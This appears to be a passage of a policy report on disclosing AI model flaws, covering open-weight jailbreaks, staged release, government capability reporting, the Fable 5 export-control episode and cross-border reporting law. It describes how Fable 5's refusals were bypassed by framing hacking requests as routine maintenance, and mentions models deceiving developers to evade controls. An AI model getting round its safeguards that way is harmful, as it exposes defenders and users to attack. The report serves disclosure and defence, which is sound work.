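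On June 25 the High Court in London issued an interim injunction, which temporarily stopped the researchers from publishing key sections of the paper. Mr Justice Birss recognized the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that the judge also thought Volkswagen or Thales would probably win at trial for breach of confidence. The researchers had extracted the algorithm from a Bulgarian company's software, and the claimants had raised doubts about how that company got it. But the software had been online since 2009, according to Bitdefender (2015), so anyone could have studied it.

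The dispute ended without a trial. After more than a year of negotiation, Verdult, Garcia and Ege published *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* in August 2015 with one sentence removed, according to The Independent's *Car-hacking scandal*. In the published version, they wrote that they understood the industry had taken measures against two of the three attacks, both of which depended on badly configured chips. The third attack exploited the core design of the cipher, which only a complete redesign could fix. They said a better chip would cost at most a dollar more per key.

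The delay may have helped with fixing the configuration problems, although nobody can say how much of that work came from the injunction and how much from the original warning. It did nothing for the core weakness in cars already on the road. The paper also included a measure that owners with a suitable card reader could take against one of the attacks, but the delay kept them from reading about it there until 2015.

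### Where the comparison breaks

Transit companies and car owners want secure products, so they have a reason to act on a warning. With an open-weight model, the person who holds the copy may be the attacker, and the possible victims have no copy to replace. Transit cards and cars also wear out, and even a slow replacement program eventually removes them, but a model file can last as long as somebody keeps copying it.

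Withholding the Megamos Crypto paper kept the attack from thieves who lacked the expertise to work it out themselves. A jailbreak for an open-weight model is less useful, because an attacker who can run the model can often download a version with the safeguards already removed. Keeping the jailbreak secret then mainly protects hosts while they install a filter.

The potential harm differs too. The Dutch court weighed publication against the risk of fare evasion and unauthorized entry to buildings, and the English court weighed it against the risk of car theft. Neither had to consider a paper that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Dutch judge said the damage comes from the product, not the publication. That is a reasonable basis for blaming NXP, but it doesn't settle what an evaluator should publish when even a small contribution to an attack could kill many people.

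Telling only the developer of an open-weight model about a flaw risks leaving hosts and businesses that sell altered versions to find out late. This happened in the Megamos case, where the researchers told the chipmaker, but the company that later sued them didn't hear about the paper until half a year after that. A coordinator should ask the developer early on who its largest known users are, and contact them itself if the developer won't.

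### A finding with no repair to wait for

CAISI, the US government's testing center, has published findings about an open-weight model without waiting for a fix. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on rented servers that it controlled, and released the results on May 1. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

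CAISI estimated the score of DeepSeek's model at 32% on a set of 285 difficult security challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI's report doesn't mention any advance notice to DeepSeek, embargo or request for a repair. These steps would have made little sense, because a score of 32% isn't a defect. Even if the model had scored 90%, DeepSeek couldn't have reduced its ability in the copies that people already had.

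Publishing quickly gave customers an independent check on the developer's claims. It also gave defenders a rough idea of how long a skill takes to spread from the best closed models to a model that anyone can download. Casper and colleagues give a similar range of 6 to 12 months, which is enough time to patch a lot of software if somebody starts when the closed model comes out. Attackers gained little, since benchmark scores don't explain how to attack anything.

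This was an easy case, though, because CAISI measured general skill and did not test the model's safeguards or its ability to help with a biological weapon. An earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models did report security shortcomings that could put app developers and consumers at risk. They could choose another model or add protections, which is a good reason to tell them. The disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) concluded from the V4 Pro report that programs for reporting vulnerabilities must now take account of altered copies that nobody controls.

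### Three ways to publish

An evaluator with a more dangerous finding could publish everything at once, withhold the details indefinitely, or notify hosts shortly before publishing a summary. How well each option works depends on the finding, which might be a method that gets past an open-weight model's refusals or a discovery that the model has a dangerous capability.

Immediate publication has a long tradition. Schneier (2008), in *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run*, called the MIFARE chip's protection "kindergarten cryptography" and criticized NXP for responding to its weakness with secrecy. Publishing the bypass immediately would let businesses add their own checks the same day, and skilled attackers would learn little because they could already remove the refusals. But publishing the working prompt would also help unskilled people who use the model through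 a host, which could have blocked the prompt with a few days' notice. If the prompt also works on closed models, publishing it would expose them too.

Publishing everything immediately is a bad idea when the flaw is dangerous knowledge. A list of the questions the model answered correctly doesn't help ordinary users protect themselves, but someone planning an attack could use it to decide which answers to trust. The details also stay useful to an attacker for as long as the model is available.

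Withholding the details indefinitely therefore works quite well for dangerous knowledge, and Transluce makes an exception to its usual practice for such cases. It is harder to justify hiding that the finding exists, because the defenders of the likely target can't prepare for a danger they haven't been told about. Keeping the bypass secret permanently does little good, because somebody else will probably find the same method or train the refusals away. Meanwhile, businesses keep relying on a safeguard that the evaluator knows is weak.

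An evaluator who withholds something can still prove later that the finding was real. When the injunction stopped the Megamos paper, Verdult and colleagues published its cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can recover the paper from the hash, but anyone given the original text can check that it matches. The version published in 2015 wouldn't match, because removing even one sentence changes the hash. An evaluator could do the same with a full report and keep an unaltered copy, which would make it harder for a developer to claim the evaluator had later exaggerated the finding.

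A short notice to hosts followed by a summary is the best default for the bypass. The notice should last about as long as hosts need to test and install a filter, probably 7 to 14 days. The private list for Linux distributors, with its 14-day maximum, is a better precedent than Project Zero's 90 days, because hosts, like distributors, handle a product that somebody else made. The deadline shouldn't depend on the developer's next release, which might be months away and won't change existing copies. The summary should name the model and any descendants known to be affected, give the success rate, and say which protections worked, but it can leave out the prompts.

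The same arrangement works for dangerous knowledge with two changes. First, hosts may be able to filter the whole subject, so they need to know the topic but not the correct answers. Second, if defenders can take a specific step, such as patching a program or screening orders for a material, the notice period should last as long as that work reasonably takes. After that, the summary could describe the broad area in which the model gives serious help and compare its ability with that of earlier models. The evaluator should keep the questions, answers and expert comments private permanently, or share them only with specialists who need them.

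If a summary leaves out the prompts, the public has to trust the evaluator, which is a drawback, particularly when the evaluator and the developer are in rival countries. A second evaluator could confirm the result in private. This is easier than with a closed model because both evaluators can run exactly the same weights, even years later, whereas the developer of a closed model may have changed or withdrawn it by then.

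### Testing before release

The developer of an open-weight model can repair every copy only before it publishes the weights. An evaluator's report of a flaw can delay the release if it arrives before then, but even a day afterward it may lead to little more than a warning.

The tests should also be harsher than for a closed model, because users can remove an open-weight model's refusals of dangerous requests. Evaluators need to test what the model can do without those refusals, and after somebody has trained it to be more dangerous. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test from August 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss, the company trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. This version still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level for biology.

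Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported running this kind of test before release. They also warn that existing tests cover only some of the ways people can alter a model, and that later improvements can take it well beyond its advertised abilities. A developer should therefore leave a margin, because someone with the weights and a year to work on them may well bring a model to a dangerous level that it narrowly missed in a two-week test.

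A developer that wants to keep dangerous material out of a model has to filter the data before training. It may learn only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much, and fixing that could mean retraining the model from scratch. The filtering itself can take little computing power. Casper and colleagues cite one method that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

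Staged release lets outside evaluators report flaws before the weights are published. The developer first offers the model only through its own service, then to more people, and publishes the weights last. During the first stages, the developer can handle reports as it would for a closed model, with an embargo, a repair and a test of the repair. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, which has released two open-weight models, favors staged releases and support for defenders because publication is irreversible. It proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.

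Staging a release delays independent research that needs the weights, including safety research, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Testing through a service also misses some problems that only appear when people can alter the model. Giving a few trusted evaluators the weights early would help catch these problems, but the weights could leak. The developer should promise in advance to postpone the release if a serious report is unresolved. Without that promise, an evaluator could report a dangerous flaw during the trial period, agree to keep quiet while the developer works on it, and then see the weights published with the flaw still in them.

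## Telling governments about dangerous capabilities

An evaluator who reports a dangerous capability only to the model's developer may not reach the people best able to respond. Those who defend the likely targets can sometimes do more than the developer, and often only a public body can organize them.

### Why a capability differs from a bug

A model that breaks into a practice network is working as built, so the remedies are to limit access to the model and to strengthen the systems an attacker could use it against. If a model is good at breaking into the systems that control water pumps, for example, the utilities have to protect those systems, and a government agency may be the only body that knows which utilities run them.

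Secrecy about a dangerous capability is meant to give defenders a head start, whereas an ordinary embargo lasts until a repair is ready. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, point out that the head start lasts only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Theft of the model's weights or a rival's equally capable model would end it.

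It is also harder to say when a capability becomes reportable, because models improve gradually. Several experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted feared that a reporting system designed for sudden jumps would miss small gains that add up. Apollo Research proposes that developers share information about "precursory" capabilities, the weaker skills that lead up to a dangerous one, as soon as they identify them and before they deploy the model.

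### The 2024 proposal

O'Brien and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adapted vulnerability disclosure to AI capabilities after interviewing 66 experts. They call a capability "dual-use" if a model performs a task so well that it poses a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Their examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Some of these capabilities are also useful for defense, and the proposal is partly meant to get them to defenders early.

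Whoever finds a dangerous capability, whether a developer, an outside evaluator or a government tester, sends evidence to the model's developer and a coordinator. The coordinator would ideally be a US government office with legal protection for those who report to it. It sorts the reports by type of danger and passes the serious ones to a working group led by a suitable agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. The groups could also include companies and civil society organizations. If a threat could kill hundreds of people or more, the President and the National Security Council take over coordination.

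In the paper's main example, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result and warns the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that operators can patch them. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model but achieves little with it, even though both models still have the capability.

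The paper estimates that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. Persuading people to report would probably be difficult, according to the paper, because companies fear leaks of trade secrets and a tester who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties. The paper therefore recommends that Congress make reporting mandatory for developers, protect whistleblowers, and assure companies that sharing a result won't expose them to regulatory liability.

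It also calls for an agreed way to set priorities. It favors categories tied to a decision, like CISA's "Track", "Attend" and "Act" for software flaws, over a numerical score. But it warns that even with categories, one official might take "high" to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000.

The proposal aims to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of a capability. An agency could use that aim to justify years of silence, a weakness that CERT/CC's rules were designed to avoid. The proposal also relies on the government to use reports mainly to help defenders, although the same information could support a ban.

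### Which parts exist

Executive Order 14110 (2023) required some developers to report certain test results to the US government, but AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) now lists the order as defunct. Other parts of the proposal exist in some form.

| Part of the proposal | What exists in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Mandatory capability reports to the federal government | The 2023 order's requirement has gone |
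| One office that receives capability reports | A clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities |
| Government testing of models | CAISI's evaluations, and a plan for classified cyber tests |
| A lead agency for each danger | Treasury leads the cyber clearinghouse; biology has no equivalent |
| A shared triage standard | A draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks only |
| Early access for defenders | Company programs, and a plan for a voluntary federal framework |

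The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse comes from a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 2(d) directs it to coordinate scans for software vulnerabilities, find and validate them, and arrange patches. Despite the name, these tasks do not include taking reports about AI models. Participation by AI companies and infrastructure operators is voluntary. The government announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle (Inside Privacy, 2026), and the White House (2026) said it had already begun to take in vulnerabilities.

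Gold Eagle could therefore help with the last step of the IAPS example, in which a capable model finds flaws and operators patch them. But the order gives it no role when an evaluator discovers that a model is unusually good at finding flaws or that a jailbreak unlocks this skill.

Section 3 of the order comes closer to covering capabilities. It directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. These provisions cover only cyber capabilities. For biological risks, War on the Rocks notes that government and industry have no established way to share information.

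Anthropic had already tried giving defenders early access. In April 2026 it gave 12 US companies its Mythos model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could repair their own software. It later added about 40 more. This program, Project Glasswing, resembles the IAPS example but has no coordinator. It soon led to a dispute about who should have access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government approved a list of 111 further organizations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50, which damaged trust between the two. Aspen Digital argues that programs like this need public rules on matters such as eligibility, much as companies publish their vulnerability disclosure policies.

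### Fable 5, from release to return

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters to block dangerous hacking requests. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government hadn't objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

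Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models, tested Fable's safeguards that week using code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused when asked openly to look for security problems but complied when the request looked like routine maintenance. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

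On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Herrera and Nolan's sources describe this as almost accidental. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies contacted senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios.

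On Friday, officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it didn't. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls by letter. These required Anthropic to get approval before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

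Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30. Fable returned on July 1, after the public had used it for three days and then lost access for more than two weeks.

### When Anthropic received the report

No public account gives the exact date when Amazon notified Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before Jassy's call on June 11. The researchers were testing a model released on June 9, so Anthropic would have had about two days at most before the White House heard. But Kahn (2026), writing in the same magazine three days earlier, said it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, and Anthropic's own timeline doesn't give the date.

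Other evidence suggests that Anthropic had the report before the export controls. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had shared the paper with her privately and that nobody had expected the controls. An Axios source cited by Kahn also suggested that consulting Moussouris may have helped bring about the controls, which makes sense only if the consultation came first. However, The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the document the White House's report, so the copy Anthropic shared may have come from officials.

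Most likely, Amazon told Anthropic first, by two days or less, and Anthropic was still assessing the finding when the government stepped in. This is not proven, because the claim of prompt notice rests on a press account with unnamed sources.

### What each side said about June 12

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the administration's account, which David Sacks, a White House adviser, posted on X. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between Fable and the hacking skills of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when Amodei refused. An official complained to Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

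Anthropic's side said that officials called at 1 p.m., cited an unspecified national security threat, and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The AI Daily Brief describes three calls in which Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but wouldn't commit to withdrawing the model. Officials replied that an NSA review of Amazon's findings was "proof". Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that the administration had asked Anthropic to take the models down within 24 hours.

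These accounts agree that officials asked for a withdrawal and that Anthropic didn't agree to one, but they differ on how much warning and explanation it got. "Declined to fix" is a harsh description if the company had only 90 minutes, since nobody could train and test a new filter in that time. Anthropic could still have paused access for a few days, which would have been easier to reverse than an attack on a bank. The government had reason to expect that kind of caution, because the company had described its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release.

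The government may also have had a reason it didn't share. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the controls came partly from suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was well founded, it would help explain the urgency, but repairing Amazon's bypass might not have addressed that access.

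### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic ran the reported tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the single exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the hacking skills that set Mythos apart. It believed the bypass had worked only on the probably harmless requests that the company's filters block as a safety margin.

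This is strong evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the bypass technique. A test that contains only flaws a weak model can find can't measure a strong model's advantage. The same bypass might have worked on harder code, where Fable's extra skill would have mattered. Anthropic was also testing its own product while trying to get it back on the market.

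Moussouris went further than Anthropic and argued that the behavior wasn't a bypass at all. Defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why a repair matters, and write tests to confirm it works. Finding a flaw is part of repairing it, so removing a model's ability to find flaws would also make it worse at repairing them. Her opinion matters because she coauthored the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic chose her, but she said it wasn't paying her.

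About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in a similar way. The number of signers shows how much defenders valued the model, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so the letter adds little evidence about the bypass.

Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. They disagreed mainly because Anthropic and Moussouris judged the bypass by what the researchers had obtained with it, whereas Sacks judged it by the capabilities the safeguard was meant to block. Sacks's standard makes sense if one successful bypass makes it likely that someone will find another that exposes more, but it would also make almost any jailbreak of a powerful model an emergency.

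CAISI, the government's testing center, examined Fable's safeguards before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Fable was released with weak safeguards, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw. CAISI's view is known only from Anthropic's summary, so the judgment would count for more if CAISI had published its tests.

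### The repair and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter for the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the attempts it misses may yield too little detail to help an attacker. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, which would let through one attempt in 1,000, compared with one in 100 at 99%. Neither figure measures how well the filter handles methods that Amazon didn't report.

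The new filter also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't weigh it against the benefit. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, but the filter's high blocking rate counts against that. The extra refusals do support Moussouris's other prediction, that any attempt at a fix would make the model less useful for defense. After Fable came back, Moussouris wrote that the restrictions were still slowing defenders down.

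When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, that model could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable found for Amazon, so the repair may have changed little about what an attacker could learn from those tasks. It would matter more for difficult code that Fable can analyze and Opus can't, a case the published comparison leaves open.

### What a disclosure procedure would have changed

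If Amazon did tell Anthropic first, it followed the usual order of notice. Telling the government soon afterward wasn't necessarily a breach, because under the IAPS proposal the finder reports to the developer and a coordinator at the same time. The bigger problem was that the warning went from one chief executive to a cabinet secretary, and Anthropic's side says it learned of the government's concern through a demand to withdraw the model. Under a written procedure, Amazon would have sent the same report to Anthropic and a technical office such as CAISI, and each would have known when the other received it.

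*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, recommends the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, as the clearinghouse for capability reports. The bureau has relevant expertise, but it also administers export controls. After June 12, a company that reported a worrying result there could reasonably fear that the same office would help take its product off the market. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, but it sits within NIST, which isn't a regulator, so companies may be more willing to report to it.

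An agreed severity test would have made the two sides state what they were measuring. Anthropic and its partners drafted their severity scale only after the dispute, so in June neither side could point to a level at which withdrawal was the expected response. A test could have narrowed the argument between Sacks and Anthropic to a question they could check, namely whether the bypass gave access to skills that other public models lacked, though it wouldn't have ended the argument.

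That check needs a comparison with other models on tasks that are hard enough to separate them. One simple measure is

g = (F − W) / (M − W),

where F is the number of tasks that Fable completes with the bypass, M is the number that Mythos completes with its safeguards off, and W is the number that the best other public model completes. Suppose that, out of 50 tasks, Mythos completes 40 and the other model 20. If Fable with the bypass completes 21, the bypass has opened 5% of the gap and is a minor problem. If it completes 38, it has opened 90%, and suspending the model while the developer works on a repair would be reasonable. If M and W are nearly equal, as they may have been on Amazon's examples, the tasks are too easy to settle the question. CAISI or the NSA could run a first version of this test without waiting for Anthropic's agreement.

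A procedure would also have given Anthropic more time. It had ninety minutes, far less than the 7 days that Project Zero allows for a flaw that attackers are already using. It would have been better to give CAISI and Anthropic a day to reproduce the bypass and run the comparison, and then to restrict the model temporarily if the result was bad. Anthropic could, for instance, have sent all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 for a few days while it trained the filter. That would have annoyed some customers but left the model available for everything else. A 14-day embargo would have covered much of the work that followed.

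A procedure might still not have prevented the order. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over other uses of its models. Officials who wanted to restrict Mythos could have waited for another occasion. A legal researcher also told Herrera and Nolan that the export control letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because the legal authorities it relied on weren't designed for models that people use over the internet. Even so, a record of the tests would have made an order easier or harder to defend, depending on how well the evidence supported it.

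Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Nolan reports. If a modest finding can lead to millions of users losing access to a model, outside evaluators may also hesitate to mention one to officials, and developers may write stricter confidentiality terms.

### When to go to a government first

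Evaluators should still report some findings to a government before telling the developer. The clearest case is an attack that is under way or about to begin, when the people in danger need a warning within hours. If someone is using a model to attack a hospital, a warned hospital can disconnect its systems, and the police or a national cybersecurity agency can usually reach it faster than an AI company can. The developer should hear soon afterward so that it can suspend the attacker's account.

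Evaluators can also take a finding to a government when they can't lawfully or safely send it to a company. For example, if a model appears to produce nuclear secrets, even passing on the evidence might be a crime, and the evaluator may not be qualified to tell whether the answer is correct. A government specialist can judge the answer and decide what the developer needs to know. A short description of the problem is enough for the first contact with the government.

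An evaluator can also reasonably go to the government first when it has good evidence that the developer is hiding a dangerous result or will publish a model's weights before anyone can respond. This reason doesn't apply when the developer has only disagreed about severity or is still checking a report it received two days ago.

For most other capability findings, it is better to tell the developer and the government agency at the same time, so that the developer can restrict access while the agency prepares defenses. This matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can do little after release. It also suits a finding like Amazon's if the finder honestly believes that it exposes a dangerous skill. Jassy's decision to tell officials is therefore easier to defend than the officials' decision to act before anyone had published a comparison with other models.

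To help officials avoid both panic and complacency, the report to the government should give the tasks, the success rates, the results for other models on the same tasks and the date when the developer learned of the finding. It should also list what the evaluator didn't test. Amazon's report, for example, would have needed to state whether the bypass worked on flaws that weaker models couldn't find. The working prompts can stay with the developer and the specialists who have to reproduce the result, since a minister or cabinet secretary doesn't need them to decide whether a power company should start patching.

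## Disclosing across borders

Amazon, Anthropic and the officials who restricted Fable 5 were all in the United States. A flaw can also pass from a finder in Tokyo to a developer in Hangzhou and a host in Amsterdam. Each may have to report the flaw to its own government or get permission to send details abroad. The chip industry faced this problem in 2017, when it had to decide which companies and governments to tell about two unusually serious flaws.

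### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in the design of processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts running them early. An attacker running code on the same machine could use the traces this leaves to read other programs' memory, including passwords. Cloud customers faced the greatest risk because many of them share one machine.

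Google Project Zero told Intel and other chip companies about the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in June 2017. Intel (2018) told the US Congress that Google extended its usual 90-day deadline to January 9, 2018, so that the companies could coordinate their fixes. Intel then briefed selected customers under confidentiality agreements. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government* reports that Lenovo in China, Arm in the UK, Microsoft and Amazon knew in advance. A person familiar with Alibaba said that it knew too.

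The embargo ended early because outside experts, according to SecurityWeek, noticed operating system developers preparing patches for what looked like a serious processor flaw. The Register, a British news site, wrote about the flaws on January 2, and full disclosure followed on January 3.

CERT/CC and the US government's emergency team, US-CERT, learned of the flaws that day, along with the public. The White House's top cybersecurity official said the NSA hadn't known beforehand either. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy* quotes a Senate committee chairman as saying that only IBM had reported contacting the US government in advance.

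Intel said it had planned to brief governments before January 9. It had seen no sign of attacks and argued that telling more people would have made a leak more likely without speeding up the fix. That is a fair point about developing the fix, but it leaves out the people who had to install it or explain it to the public. US-CERT first linked to an advisory saying that only a new chip would fully remove the flaws, then told users to install patches. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, was still testing its fix on January 19.

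Intel's early notice to Chinese companies drew a separate complaint. Jake Williams, a former NSA employee, called it a "near certainty" that Beijing knew of the companies' conversations with Intel, because Chinese authorities monitor such communications. Alibaba called any suggestion that it had shared the information baseless, and researchers had no evidence of misuse. But Intel had told companies within the Chinese government's reach without telling its own government, which was bound to look bad once people found out.

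In *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018), Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, judged the disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre "reasonably successful" but too secretive. CERT/CC usually tells more organizations and accepts a higher risk of leaks. Manion knew of only a few leaks by organizations it had told, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. Manion didn't settle which governments a company should tell. Microsoft gives qualifying governments five days' notice, which would have come too late for Meltdown and Spectre because they became public six days early.

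Repairs to an open-weight AI model could reveal a flaw in the same way. If the developer publishes a filter for hosts to install, anyone can study it for clues.

### Legal deadlines for reporting a flaw

An embargo is a private agreement, so it can't excuse a company from a reporting law. But most of these laws deal with attacks and accidents, and an evaluator's finding is usually neither.

| Law | Who must report, and how fast | Does an unexploited jailbreak start the clock? |
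| --- | --- | --- |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Product makers, to the industry ministry, within 2 days | Possibly |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Product makers, to a national response team and ENISA: a warning in 24 hours, details in 72, a final report 14 days after a fix | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No |
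| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state, within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost never |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state, within 72 hours | Almost never |

Under Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a vulnerability in its product must file a report within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. According to SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European bodies, the report includes the product's name and version and the flaw's technical characteristics, harm and reach. SESEC's list doesn't mention a working attack, although a good technical description could reveal a lot about how to build one.

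The rules cover "network products", which include software. In December 2025 a research institute launched a database of AI product vulnerabilities under the industry ministry's guidance, according to Zhitong Caijing (2025). The ministry therefore seems to treat AI products as covered, but that doesn't settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. DeepSeek told CERT/CC in 2025 that the jailbreak of its model wasn't one, and on that view the two-day deadline wouldn't apply. A coordinator should plan for the deadline anyway. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, a company that refuses to correct a breach of the rules, or whose breach has severe consequences, faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan.

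*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces where the reports go. The ministry shares them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. One of the partners that can see reports through CNCERT/CC's database is an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. The evidence for this route is good, but it doesn't show what the agency does with any particular report.

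Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required reports of severe security incidents and of vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has exploited. *Policy Pulse* summarizes the reporting schedule as 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. An evaluator's own test does not count as either kind of event. Many chatbots may also fall outside the law, which covers products such as devices and installed software, and the online services those products need to work. A phone app built on a model is more likely to be covered than a website.

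The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A jailbreak that has only worked in a test causes none of these harms, so it does not count as a serious incident. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, including 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and 10 for a death.

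California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, so most of what evaluators find about deception wouldn't qualify. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) notes that California and New York both set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The two laws put no duties on researchers and give them no safe harbor.

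During an ordinary embargo, China's rules are the most likely to require that an AI flaw be reported to a government. If someone uses the flaw in a serious attack, several of the other reporting deadlines could start running on the same day.

### What a finder in China may send abroad

China's rules also restrict finders, but according to Duan and Xie, they encourage rather than require finders to report to the ministry. Cary and Del Rosso suspect the duty to report is wider in practice, because regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud unit after the unit failed to report the Log4j flaw, which was in someone else's software.

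A finder may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has acted on it, unless the authorities have assessed the case. A finder also may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai finds a jailbreak that works on three American models. If the jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the laboratory may tell each American developer about its own model, but it may not send the report to CERT/CC or the UK's AI Security Institute. The laboratory would have to coordinate the disclosure itself, and the three companies might not learn that they had the same problem.

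*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that China's commerce and science ministries proposed in October 2026 to restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. In the meantime, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies. Technology that is already public, for example through open-source release or academic papers, is exempt. A description of one flaw probably wouldn't count as vulnerability discovery technology, but an automated system for finding jailbreaks might. The laboratory in Shanghai should therefore keep its report separate from the software that produced it.

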